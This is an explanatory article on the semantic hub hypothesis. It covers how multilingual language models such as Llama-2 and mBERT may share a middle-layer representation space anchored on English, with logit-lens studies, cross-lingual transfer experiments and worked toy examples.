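# The semantic hub hypothesis: do language models represent different languages and modalities in one shared space?

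## What the hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text rather than writing the rules of prediction themselves. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions become good. The model can then use the same weights to answer a question in Chinese, finish a Python program and, if its developers have also trained it on pictures, describe a photograph.

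This works even for languages that make up very little of the training data. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, is used in many of the experiments on this topic. Its training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. The Chinese portion still came to about 2.6 billion words and pieces of words, but that is little text from which to learn about the world a second time. Either the model keeps its languages apart and learns each one from its own share of the data, or it brings them together somewhere inside, so that what it learns from English also helps with languages that have less data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the same two possibilities for the company's Claude models: a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or one core that serves every language.

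The semantic hub hypothesis is a version of the second answer. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed that a language model maps every type of input into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. They count each language as a separate data type, along with code, arithmetic, images and sound. They also proposed that the space is anchored on the language that dominates the training data, usually English. The name comes from a theory of the human brain in which one region, the hub, combines information from sense-specific regions, the spokes. The hypothesis built on *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of Llama-2 while it did simple word tasks in other languages.

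### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 of them. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers: 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model, 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Models of this design are transformers, and their layers work by addition. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier positions, and adds it to the current vector:

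hidden state after layer *j* = hidden state after layer *j* − 1 + update from layer *j*

The hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. It has the same number of dimensions at every layer, which the test for an anchor requires.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a prediction using a second table, the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as a hidden state. A single token's row is also called its unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by the token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product of the two vectors, is the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Because the hidden state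 at one position is used to predict the token at the next, a state in a middle layer may already be more closely related to the next token than to the current one.

A typical vision-language model cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a vector and processes these vectors in the same transformer layers as the text. Many such models have a text-only vocabulary, so they can score only text tokens as possible outputs, even when the input includes an image.

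A hidden state is a vector with thousands of dimensions. Two hidden states are usually compared by cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The two inequalities

Wu and colleagues start from an idealised procedure in which a model maps the text so far into a representation of its meaning, works out in that representation how the text might continue, and then puts the result into the words of the required language. They assign these steps to the early, middle and last layers. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) notes that several other groups have arrived at much the same picture, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a matching pattern in the hidden states, which start out specific to each language,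 converge, and separate again near the output.

That hidden states for the same meaning lie "near" each other is too vague to test as it stands. Wu and colleagues make it precise with a comparison. Take a Chinese sentence *w*, its English translation *w′* and an unrelated English sentence *u*, and write M for the hidden state that represents a sentence, in practice the state at its last token in some chosen layer. Inequality 1 is then

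sim(M(*w*), M(*w′*)) > sim(M(*w*), M(*u*))

where sim is cosine similarity. The Chinese sentence has to be closer to its translation than to the unrelated English sentence.

A raw similarity score between translations is hard to interpret in a space with so many dimensions. Suppose all hidden states in a layer share one large component that has nothing to do with meaning, so that two unrelated sentences have the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, even though the parts in which they differ are orthogonal. A score of 0.99 for a pair of translations in this layer would therefore not be evidence that the model represents their shared meaning. Comparing the pair with an unrelated sentence addresses this problem, because the common component raises both sides of the inequality and only the difference between them matters. In their experiments, the researchers often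 make this comparison by subtracting the average similarity of mismatched pairs from the average similarity of matching pairs, separately for each layer.

Because *w′* and *u* are both in English, whatever marks a hidden state as English affects both sides of the comparison about equally. Inequality 1 can therefore hold even if a model's Chinese and English states form two clearly distinct clusters, provided that meaning varies along matching directions within each. A positive result is evidence that the model represents meaning with a common structure across the two languages, but not that it has dropped the information about which language it is processing.

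Inequality 2 concerns the anchor. In the researchers' own illustration, a model with mostly English training data receives a Chinese prefix that means "This paper is so hard to". A natural next word is "write". The inequality requires that

sim(M(prefix), emb("write")) > sim(M(prefix), emb(Chinese word for "write"))

where emb is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. In the middle layers, that is, the hidden state has to lie closer to the English continuation than to the Chinese one, even though the input is Chinese and the model will go on to output Chinese.

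Here sim is the plain dot product, the same operation that produces the model's final scores, so it depends on the length of a token's row as well as its direction. Row lengths vary. In the largest Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues measured a mean length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The inequality also needs a token on each side. When the vocabulary has no tokens for images or sounds, the right side can't be computed, so Wu and colleagues test only Inequality 1. They can still check whether the hidden state for a red patch lies near the word "red", but not whether it lies nearer to the word than to a visual counterpart. The anchoring part of the hypothesis is therefore better supported for languages and code than for images and sound.

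### The logit lens

Testing Inequality 2 requires a way to relate a middle-layer hidden state to words. One such method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It applies the unembedding matrix and softmax directly to the hidden state, as if that state had come from the last layer.

A toy model with three tokens, "flower", "花" (Chinese for "flower") and "the", illustrates the computation. Its task is to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. Its hidden states have three entries, and the rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, −1, 0) for "flower", (1, 1, 0) for "花" and (0, 0, 0) for "the". The first entry represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. In this example, the hidden state is (3, −1, 5) in a middle layer and (3.5,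 1.5, 0) in a late one. The dot product of the middle-layer state with the row for "flower" is 3 + 1 = 4, and with the row for "花" it is 3 − 1 = 2. The score for "the" is 0. Softmax exponentiates these scores to get 54.6, 7.4 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 63, to get the probabilities.

| | flower | 花 | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle layer, probability | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
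| Late layer, score | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Late layer, probability | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so whichever of two tokens has the higher probability under the logit lens also has the larger dot product with the hidden state. Wu and colleagues use this equivalence to test Inequality 2. In the toy model, the inequality holds in the middle layer but not in the late one.

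In the toy model's vectors, the entry for the concept barely moves, from 3 to 3.5, while the entry for language changes sign. The probabilities alone make it look as if the model first produced an English word and then translated it. The third entry is the largest number in the middle-layer state, at 5, but it does not affect the probabilities because every row of the unembedding matrix has a zero there. Wendler and colleagues point out that hidden states in real models can also hold information, for instance about the context or the target language, in directions that hardly affect the scores. Later layers can use this information even though the logit lens misses it. In Llama-2, token rows extend in every direction, but they are concentrated in some and sparse in others.

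*interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why the logit lens should work. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep their roles from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. If every layer first rotated the whole vector in some arbitrary way and then carried out exactly the same computation as before, the model's output would be identical, but the logit lens would return nonsense. A meaningless reading is therefore much less informative than a meaningful one.

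*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens is unreliable and fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. The failure on BLOOM matters because its mix of training languages is fairly balanced, which makes it the natural model for testing what anchors the shared space when no language dominates.

Many papers assign a whole language to a middle-layer hidden state, called its latent language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, caution that researchers infer a latent language with a probe rather than observe it directly. Different probes use different evidence. For example, a hidden state can lie among the states that French sentences typically produce and still decode to an English word under the logit lens. Inequality 1 uses the positions of hidden states relative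 to one another, and Inequality 2 uses what they decode to.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis makes three claims that need separate evidence. The sharing claim is that inputs with the same meaning get similar hidden states whatever their data type, and Inequality 1 tests it. The anchoring claim is that the shared space lies closest to the words of the dominant language, and Inequality 2 tests it. The use claim is that the model computes its output from the shared space, so changing the space changes the output.

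Neither inequality shows whether the model uses the shared representations. A pattern in the hidden states could be what Wu and colleagues call a "vestigial byproduct" of training, which has no effect on the later layers. To rule this out, researchers have to alter a hidden state while the model is running and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. For example, they might subtract the hidden state for the English word "Bad" from that for "Good", add the result while the model continues a Spanish text, and check whether the Spanish becomes more favourable. If it does, the later layers respond to the change, but it is harder to establish whether the model relies on the same directions when nobody intervenes.

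Sharing does not require an anchor. In the toy model, suppose the English and Chinese words for flower both lead to the middle-layer state (3, 0, 0). The two inputs then have identical states, but "flower" and "花" both score 3, so neither language leads. BLOOM may be a real example. Wu and colleagues found that its hidden states were more alike for translations than for mismatched sentences, but that no language clearly led in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without clear meaning. Because the logit lens has problems on BLOOM, the second finding could mean either that the model has no anchor or that it has one the lens cannot detect. The finding on sharing does not depend on the lens.

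A model can also use a shared representation that is not anchored to English. If the later layers of the toy model compute their output from (3, 0, 0), then changing the 3 changes the output in both languages, even though the representation is no closer to English. Anthropic describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. This account does not require the features to be closer to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

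The anchoring claim also includes the assumption that the anchor will be the language with the largest share of the training data, which is plausible but not inevitable. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined which languages act as hubs for grammar, meaning that interventions carry over well between them and the others. Similarity to the other languages was generally a better predictor than the amount of training data. A hub in this sense is different from the language whose words lie nearest to the hidden states, so the result does not contradict Inequality 2. However, "the central language of a model" can refer to either one, and they may be different languages.

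### The rival accounts

Wu and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with the simplest alternative, in which the model processes each data type in its own separate subspace. Few researchers now defend this view in its pure form. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that languages occupy overlapping subspaces, with some components shared and others specific to one language. The open question is how large the overlap is and what it contains.

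A second account is that English words appear in the middle layers because the model translates its input into English, reasons in English and translates the answer back. English is then a pivot in the ordinary sense. The idea has some appeal because telling a model to translate a question into English before answering it can improve the answer. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report describing a model that thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) interprets earlier findings in the same way. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) makes the related but more cautious claim that models make decisions about meaning in a space closer to English than to other languages.

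Wendler and colleagues settled on a third account, in which the model works with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others because English dominated the training data. The toy model fits this account because it has one entry for the concept and another for the bias toward English.

For a model with mostly English training data that is processing Chinese text, the accounts lead to different expectations.

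| Account | Inequality 1 | Logit lens in the middle layers | Intervention with English material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspaces | Fails | Chinese words, or nothing readable | No systematic effect on the Chinese output |
| Literal translation through English | Holds | English words | Changes the Chinese output |
| Neutral concepts that lean toward English | Holds | English words ahead of Chinese ones | Changes the Chinese output, and Chinese material should work on English text too |

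The second and third accounts agree almost everywhere in the table. Both are consistent with English words appearing under the logit lens, which is the evidence people cite most often for the claim that models think in English. Other observations could distinguish the two accounts. If the middle-layer state were simply an English word, most of it would lie in directions that affect the token scores, whereas a concept could also include a great deal that does not affect them. A literal translation into English would lose distinctions that English does not make, such as the one between French *tu* and *vous*, unless the model stored them somewhere else. A neutral concept could include them. If the training data had a balanced mix of languages, a neutral concept space should remain shared but no longer lean toward English, while a model that depended on a pivot would still need some language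 to translate into.

The two accounts also differ on whether concept and language are separable. If concept and language occupy different parts of the hidden state, researchers should be able to change either one in the output without changing the other. They can test this with activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observe the output. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites patching experiments that changed concept and language independently. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents the meaning. Both findings favour neutral concepts over literal translation.

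The semantic hub hypothesis is closest to this third account, although some of its wording suggests translation. Wu and colleagues write that a model "thinks" (their quotation marks) in English before it returns to Chinese. But their definition of anchoring requires only that the dominant language make the shared space interpretable "to an extent" through the logit lens. This requirement is much weaker than translation, and a concept space that leans toward English would meet it.

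Different accounts may also be right for different things a model does. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that translation relies in significant part on features that also serve tasks in a single language, and adds that translation-specific mechanisms probably exist too. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) asks when a model shares computation across languages. Its test case is subject-verb agreement. Two languages may have the same agreement rule but express it with different endings, so a model could share the computation for the rule and still need separate machinery for the endings.

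## Transfer experiments on multilingual encoders before large language models

Several years before Wendler and colleagues found English words inside Llama-2, researchers were asking whether languages share a space in an older type of model, the multilingual encoder. An encoder is a transformer that turns text into hidden states for another program, such as a classifier, rather than writing text itself. The best-known encoder is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

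Unlike Llama-2, BERT uses the words on both sides of each position. It can't usefully be trained to predict the next word, because that word is already in its input. Instead, masked-word training hides about 15 percent of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the rest of the text.

Google trained multilingual BERT, or mBERT, with the same method on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The model has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and a single vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces. Google gave it no parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and no marker for the language of a sentence. The training objective did not reward the model for giving a sentence and its translation similar hidden states. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) presented XLM-R, a larger encoder also trained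 on masked words without parallel text. Its training data was more than two terabytes of web pages in 100 languages.

### Learning a task in one language and doing it in another

Researchers fine-tune an encoder for a task by adding an output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, all the labelled examples are in one language, usually English, and the test is in another. Wu and Dredze (2019) used this method in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* to study whether mBERT has one representation for all its languages or a separate one for each. If each language had its own unrelated space, an output layer trained on English hidden states would be useless on Chinese ones.

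One of their five tasks was XNLI, a set of English sentence pairs with human translations into 14 other languages. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about 33 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on English alone, mBERT scored 82.1 percent in English, 74.3 in Spanish, 69.3 in Chinese and 50.4 in Swahili. XLM-R later raised the average over all 15 languages from 66.3 to 80.9 percent, and the Swahili score to 73.9.

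Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, studied what made transfer succeed or fail. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Many names are spelled alike across languages, so mBERT could have succeeded just by recognising them. To test this, they compared it with the original BERT, which was trained only on English. The English model's scores depended on how many word pieces the names in the two languages shared, and were near zero between different scripts. mBERT's scores hardly depended on this overlap, and were between 40 and 70 out of 100 even for language pairs with almost none.

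After fine-tuning on only Urdu examples to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, mBERT labelled 91.1 percent of Hindi words correctly, even though Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Fine-tuning on Hindi gave 97.1 percent. Transfer from English to Bulgarian, which also use different scripts, reached 87.1 percent, but transfer from English to Japanese reached only 49.4 percent.

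Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the reason. English and Bulgarian put the verb between subject and object, and Japanese puts it last. Their averages only partly support this. Models fine-tuned on a language with English-type order scored 81.6 percent on other such languages and 66.5 percent on verb-final ones. But models fine-tuned on a verb-final language did about equally badly on both groups, scoring 64.2 percent on other verb-final languages and 64.0 percent on the rest. The verb-final group includes Basque, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, which are not related to one another, while most of the other group is European. Some of the apparent effect of word order may therefore come from relatedness. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) found a moderate correlation of 0.46, excluding English itself, between mBERT's accuracy on XNLI and how similar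 a language's word order is to that of English.

Transfer is weaker evidence for a shared space than Inequality 1, because the output layer uses only the directions of the hidden state that matter for its task. The other directions could differ completely between languages.

### Removing the suspected causes

Since no part of mBERT's training asked for a shared space, researchers wanted to know where it came from. Pires and colleagues proposed that some tokens acted as anchors. Numbers, web addresses and names such as "DNA" occur in many languages and have the same input vector in all of them. They might pull the words around them into a common region, and those words might then pull in others. (These anchor points are individual shared tokens, and have nothing to do with the anchoring claim about the dominant language.)

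K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested whether transfer depends on word pieces shared between languages. They trained BERT models on two languages at a time, and for some models they shifted the Unicode number of every English character by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" has the grammar, content and word frequencies of English but shares no word pieces with any other language. With Fake-English in place of English, accuracy on XNLI fell only from 72.3 to 70.9 percent for Spanish, from 66.4 to 65.7 for Russian and from 60.1 to 59.6 for Hindi. Most of the transfer survived even for Spanish, which is the more informative case because Russian and Hindi are written in different scripts from English and had little overlap to remove.

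In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) later qualified this result. They constructed altered versions of four natural languages, changing features such as script and word order, and found that a lack of shared word pieces significantly harms transfer when the languages also differ in word order. Transfer between similar languages seems to work without shared tokens.

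The number of layers mattered more. K and colleagues fine-tuned models on Fake-English and tested them on Russian, varying the number of layers while keeping the total parameter count between 133 and 139 million. With one layer, accuracy was 66.6 percent in Fake-English and 45.0 percent in Russian, a gap of 21.6 points. The gap was 13.3 points with 12 layers and 11.3 with 24. The number of attention heads, the parallel units a layer uses to gather information from other positions, made little difference. A 12-layer model with a single head had a gap of 14.2 points.

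They also shuffled the words within training sentences to try to remove the similarity in word order. Under the heaviest shuffling, accuracy dropped from 59.6 to 43.1 percent on Hindi and from 70.9 to 62.5 percent on Spanish. Similar word order probably contributes less than these drops suggest, because shuffling also leaves a model with less to learn about each language by itself. When the second language consisted of random words drawn at their natural frequencies, transfer fell almost to chance, so word frequencies alone are not enough to align two languages.

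In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of sharing tokens and sharing layers. (This Wu is not the first author of the semantic hub paper.) They trained eight-layer models on English and one other language. To remove shared tokens, they added a language prefix to every word in the vocabulary, so "DNA" had separate entries in English and French. To remove shared layers, they gave each language its own lower layers. The table shows accuracy on XNLI after fine-tuning on English.

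| Model | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| No shared tokens | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Separate input vectors and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Removing the shared tokens lowered scores by 1.1 points on average. Separating six of the eight layers lowered them by 22.6 points, and separating the input vectors as well brought scores for Russian and Chinese close to what guessing would give. The loss was greater for languages less similar to English. Transfer did not depend on the two languages having encyclopedia articles on the same subjects. Replacing the non-English Wikipedia with general web text lowered the average by only 1.4 points.

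Their explanation is that different languages produce similarly shaped representations, and that a model with limited capacity saves space by overlapping them. As evidence for the similar shapes, they showed that a rotation roughly aligns the representations of BERT models trained on separate languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* has since extended this finding to newer models.

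Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, went further and removed joint training itself. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a BERT model on English text only.
2. Freeze all its layers, discard the English input vectors, and learn new ones for a second language by masked-word training on text in that language.
3. Put the English vectors back and fine-tune the layers on an English task.
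4. Swap in the vectors for the second language and run the test.

Apart from a few special symbols, the two languages share no tokens, and the layers' weights are never updated on text in the second language. The basic version still averaged 67.8 percent on XNLI. Giving each language its own position vectors and adding random noise during fine-tuning raised this to 70.0 percent. A comparable model trained on both languages together reached 71.1 percent.

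The researchers worried that XNLI might be solvable by matching individual words, so they built XQuAD, a harder test that requires finding the answer to a question within a paragraph. The basic frozen model scored 61.1 and the jointly trained model 67.0. Adding small layers that could adapt to the new language raised the frozen model's score to 66.8. Layers trained only on English can thus be largely reused for Chinese or Arabic, provided that the new language's words enter the network in a suitable form, though the harder task needed some adjustment deeper in the network.

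Joint training can also reduce accuracy. Conneau and colleagues trained models of a fixed size on increasing numbers of languages. Languages with little text gained at first, but beyond about 15 languages accuracy declined for all languages. The overall XNLI score fell from 71.8 percent with 7 languages to 67.7 percent with 100. Using a larger model reduced the decline. These results are consistent with languages sharing some of a network's capacity and competing for the rest.

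### Where in the network the languages meet

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, located the shared part of mBERT by replacing the trained weights of two adjacent layers with random numbers, fine-tuning the model as usual and measuring the change in performance. One task was parsing, in which the model identifies the grammatical relations between words. With layers 1 and 2 randomised, a model fine-tuned on English lost 0.96 points in English but an average of 15.77 points in other languages. With layers 11 and 12 randomised, it lost 0.09 points in English and gained 1.00 in the other languages.

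The trained weights in the first two layers help specifically with transfer between languages, not just with unfamiliar text. When the researchers tested the English model on English literature, randomising these layers lowered its score by 0.91 points. On French translations of the original English test sentences, the score fell by 5.82 points.

Muller and colleagues also compared the hidden states of sentences and their translations using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly the two sets are arranged. The measure ignores rotations of the space, so two arrangements with a similar shape score high even if the translations lie far apart. Between English and Russian, similarity rose to about 78 percent at layer 5 and then declined. Randomising the lower layers reduced this similarity. Across languages, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer performance was 0.76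 for parsing and 0.47 for finding names.

In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) and a fuller study, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), Libovický, Rosa and Fraser tested whether translations have similar representations. They considered zero-shot transfer too indirect, because a classifier may overfit to the language of its training examples or use hidden information about the input language, so they preferred tests without any training. In sentence retrieval, for example, they averaged each sentence's hidden states and looked for the closest of 3,000 sentences in another language, counting the result as correct if it was the translation.

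Following an idea of Pires and colleagues, they assumed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. Averaging the vectors of many sentences in one language should cancel most of what varies between them, including their meanings, and leave what they share, such as the language's frequent function words. Subtracting this average from each vector should then remove the language part and keep the meaning. The method requires labels for which language each sentence is in, but no translations.

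An encoder could represent two English sentences, one about a cat and one about a train, and their Spanish translations as four vectors. In this example, the first number in each vector depends on the language and the second on the meaning.

| Sentence | Original vector | Language mean | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, cat | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, −1) |
| English, train | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (0, 1) |
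| Spanish, cat | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Spanish, train | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

Before the subtraction, the English train sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with its translation and 0.99 with the Spanish cat sentence, so retrieval picks the cat sentence. Afterwards, the similarity is 1 with the translation and −1 with the cat sentence, because the two languages encode the meaning identically apart from the offset between them. This offset can also make Inequality 1 fail, even though the languages share an encoding of meaning. The original Spanish cat vector, for example, is closer to the English train sentence (0.99) than to its own translation (0.86).

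In the real models, subtracting the mean raised retrieval accuracy from 77.6 to 83.8 percent for mBERT and from 88.3 to 92.3 percent for XLM-R. Both models did best at layer 8 of 12. Pires and colleagues had likewise seen accuracy fall in mBERT's last layers, and suggested that the model needs more information about the language there to predict a missing word.

The languages did not merge completely, however. A simple classifier could identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in with 96.0 percent accuracy. Subtracting each language's mean lowered this only to 85.3 percent, so language identity must involve more than a constant offset. The shared meaning was also rather coarse. When Libovický and colleagues used the similarity between a sentence and its machine translation to estimate translation quality, they found practically no correlation with the number of errors, even after subtracting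 the means.

K and colleagues had found another limit when they gave their models XNLI pairs whose two sentences were in different languages. Accuracy was 57.9 percent when the first sentence was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish, compared with 70.9 percent when both were in Spanish. If the two languages had been interchangeable inside the model, mixing them should have made little difference.

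### English as a source and English as an anchor

By 2021, experiments on models trained without parallel text had given the sharing claim solid support for languages, at least in this partial form. Researchers had hardly considered the anchoring claim. English was prominent in these experiments mainly because most labelled data were in English, so models were usually fine-tuned on it. That does not show that the hidden states lay closest to English words. Testing this would have required comparing middle-layer states with the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, but the encoder studies compared sentences with other sentences.

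The encoders were also less dominated by English than Llama-2. XLM-R's training text included 301 gigabytes of English and 278 of Russian, although the Russian amounted to fewer than half as many tokens. Conneau and colleagues evened out the mix by sampling each language in proportion to its share of the sentences raised to the power of 0.3, so a language with a thousandth as many sentences as English still appears about an eighth as often. In mBERT, English was not always the closest neighbour either. Libovický and colleagues' retrieval from Czech was more accurate into Russian (83.6 percent) than into English (80.3 percent). Artetxe and colleagues' model did have a space formed by English, but only because they froze it before adding the second language.

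Muller and colleagues came closest to testing the use claim when they randomised layers, which reduced both the alignment between languages and the transfer. But replacing all the weights in two layers destroys much else besides the alignment, and they then fine-tuned the model before measuring the result. Testing the use claim requires changing a hidden state in a running model, which they did not do.

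## Reading the middle layers: translations and the detour through English

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2's hidden states at every layer and checked whether the correct next word in the prompt's language scored higher than its English equivalent. The encoder studies had not made this comparison. Llama-2's training text was almost 90 percent English, so any detour through English should be easy to see.

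### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, and many tokens belong to several languages. "An", for instance, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore needed prompts whose next token was obvious and clearly in one language. Chinese worked best because many Chinese words are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary. The researchers collected 139 such words, mostly nouns, whose English translations are also single tokens. Because both words are single tokens, the lens gives their probabilities directly.

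Only 43 percent of the German words in the study, 55 percent of the French and 13 percent of the Russian are single tokens, so for these languages the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow". They also dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English translation, such as French "photographier", because "photo" could begin either word.

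A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth without one, ending in `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese". A repetition prompt has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, and the model only has to copy the last word. A cloze prompt asks for the word missing from a sentence, such as one about something people grow in gardens and give as a present.

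### From "fleur" to 花

The last token of the translation prompt is an opening quotation mark, and the model has to turn its vector, layer by layer, into one that predicts 花. In the first half of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the logit lens yields nothing that fits the context. Then "flower" becomes the top prediction, although the prompt contains no English. 花 replaces it only in the final layers.

Averaged over 353 prompts for translating German, French or Russian words into Chinese, the results look the same in all three sizes of Llama-2. The probability of the English word rises sharply around the middle layers and then declines. The probability of the Chinese word rises slowly, overtakes that of the English word, and jumps in the last five layers. The cloze task showed the same pattern.

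In the middle layers, the hidden states favour English words in general, not just "flower". Wendler and colleagues mapped the 70B model's hidden states together with the tokens, placing a state closer to a token the higher the probability the lens gives that token. The English words formed one cluster and the Chinese words another. When the model translated from German to Chinese, its hidden states moved through the English cluster before they reached the Chinese one.

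The detour through English was less clear when the task was to repeat a word. Copying should not require any English, yet in most languages the probability of the English word still rose first. In Chinese, the correct word rose together with its English counterpart or even ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason, because all their Chinese words are single tokens and the detour seems weaker where a language has tokens of its own. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token in Llama-2, but on the copying task Estonian was already ahead of English in the middle layers. Translation into Estonian did go through English, as did the Chinese tasks in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

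### Three phases and token energy

For the 70B model, the researchers also measured the entropy of the lens's prediction at each layer. Entropy describes how spread out a prediction is, and an entropy of *n* bits corresponds to 2ⁿ equally likely tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. Together with a second measure, token energy, entropy divides the translation task into three phases.

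| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language that leads under the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In the first phase, the lens spreads its probability over the equivalent of 16,000 tokens, which is almost no prediction at all. In the second, it narrows this to the equivalent of two to four tokens. The meaning of the answer is therefore readable about thirty layers before the Chinese word becomes the most probable.

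Token energy measures how much of a hidden state bears on the choice of the next token. Any part of the state at right angles to a token's row in the unembedding matrix adds nothing to that token's score. Llama-2's rows are concentrated in some directions: the leading quarter of their principal components, the independent directions in which they vary most, accounts for half of the variance. Wendler and colleagues' definition takes this unevenness into account:

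(token energy)² = mean squared cosine between the hidden state and all token rows ÷ mean squared cosine between pairs of token rows

The squared energy of the token rows averages 100 percent on this scale. A low value means the hidden state points mostly in directions that few tokens use.

In the toy model with "flower" and "花", the token energy calculation leaves out "the" because its row of zeros has no direction. The other two rows, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), are at right angles, so the mean squared cosine over all pairs is 0.5, counting each row's pairing with itself. The middle-layer state (3, −1, 5) has squared cosines of 0.23 and 0.06 with the two rows, which average 0.14. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.29, and the square root of that is the token energy, 0.53. The same steps give 1 for the late state (3.5, 1.5, 0). The middle-layer state has less token energy because its largest entry, the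 5, is in the third coordinate, where both rows are zero.

Because of these measurements, Wendler and colleagues do not say that Llama-2 works in English. If the model first produced the English word and then translated it, token energy should jump at about layer 41, when the English word appears. Instead, it stays at about 20 percent for another thirty layers and rises only when the Chinese word replaces the English one. They think the middle layers hold a concept along with other information, such as the context and the language the answer should be in, and the last layers discard whatever is not needed to predict the next word. On this view, English words score highest in the middle because they lie closest to the concept, which makes English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

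They illustrate this with a globe. The token rows lie around the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other, and the poles represent information that doesn't affect the next token. A hidden state starts at the north pole and first moves toward the concept. At that point English words score higher than Chinese ones because, in this sketch, the concept makes up a larger part of their vectors. The state then travels along the equator to the Chinese side.

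The timing of the rise in token energy is better evidence for this reading than the low level before it. Token energy reaches only 30 percent even in the last layers, where the model is about to output a word, so a state with 20 percent could still represent an English word. The low value also doesn't show that the rest of the state is neutral between languages. The logit lens treats the rest as noise, and the researchers write that they have little understanding of how the concept space is structured.

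### Translations and next words in ordinary text

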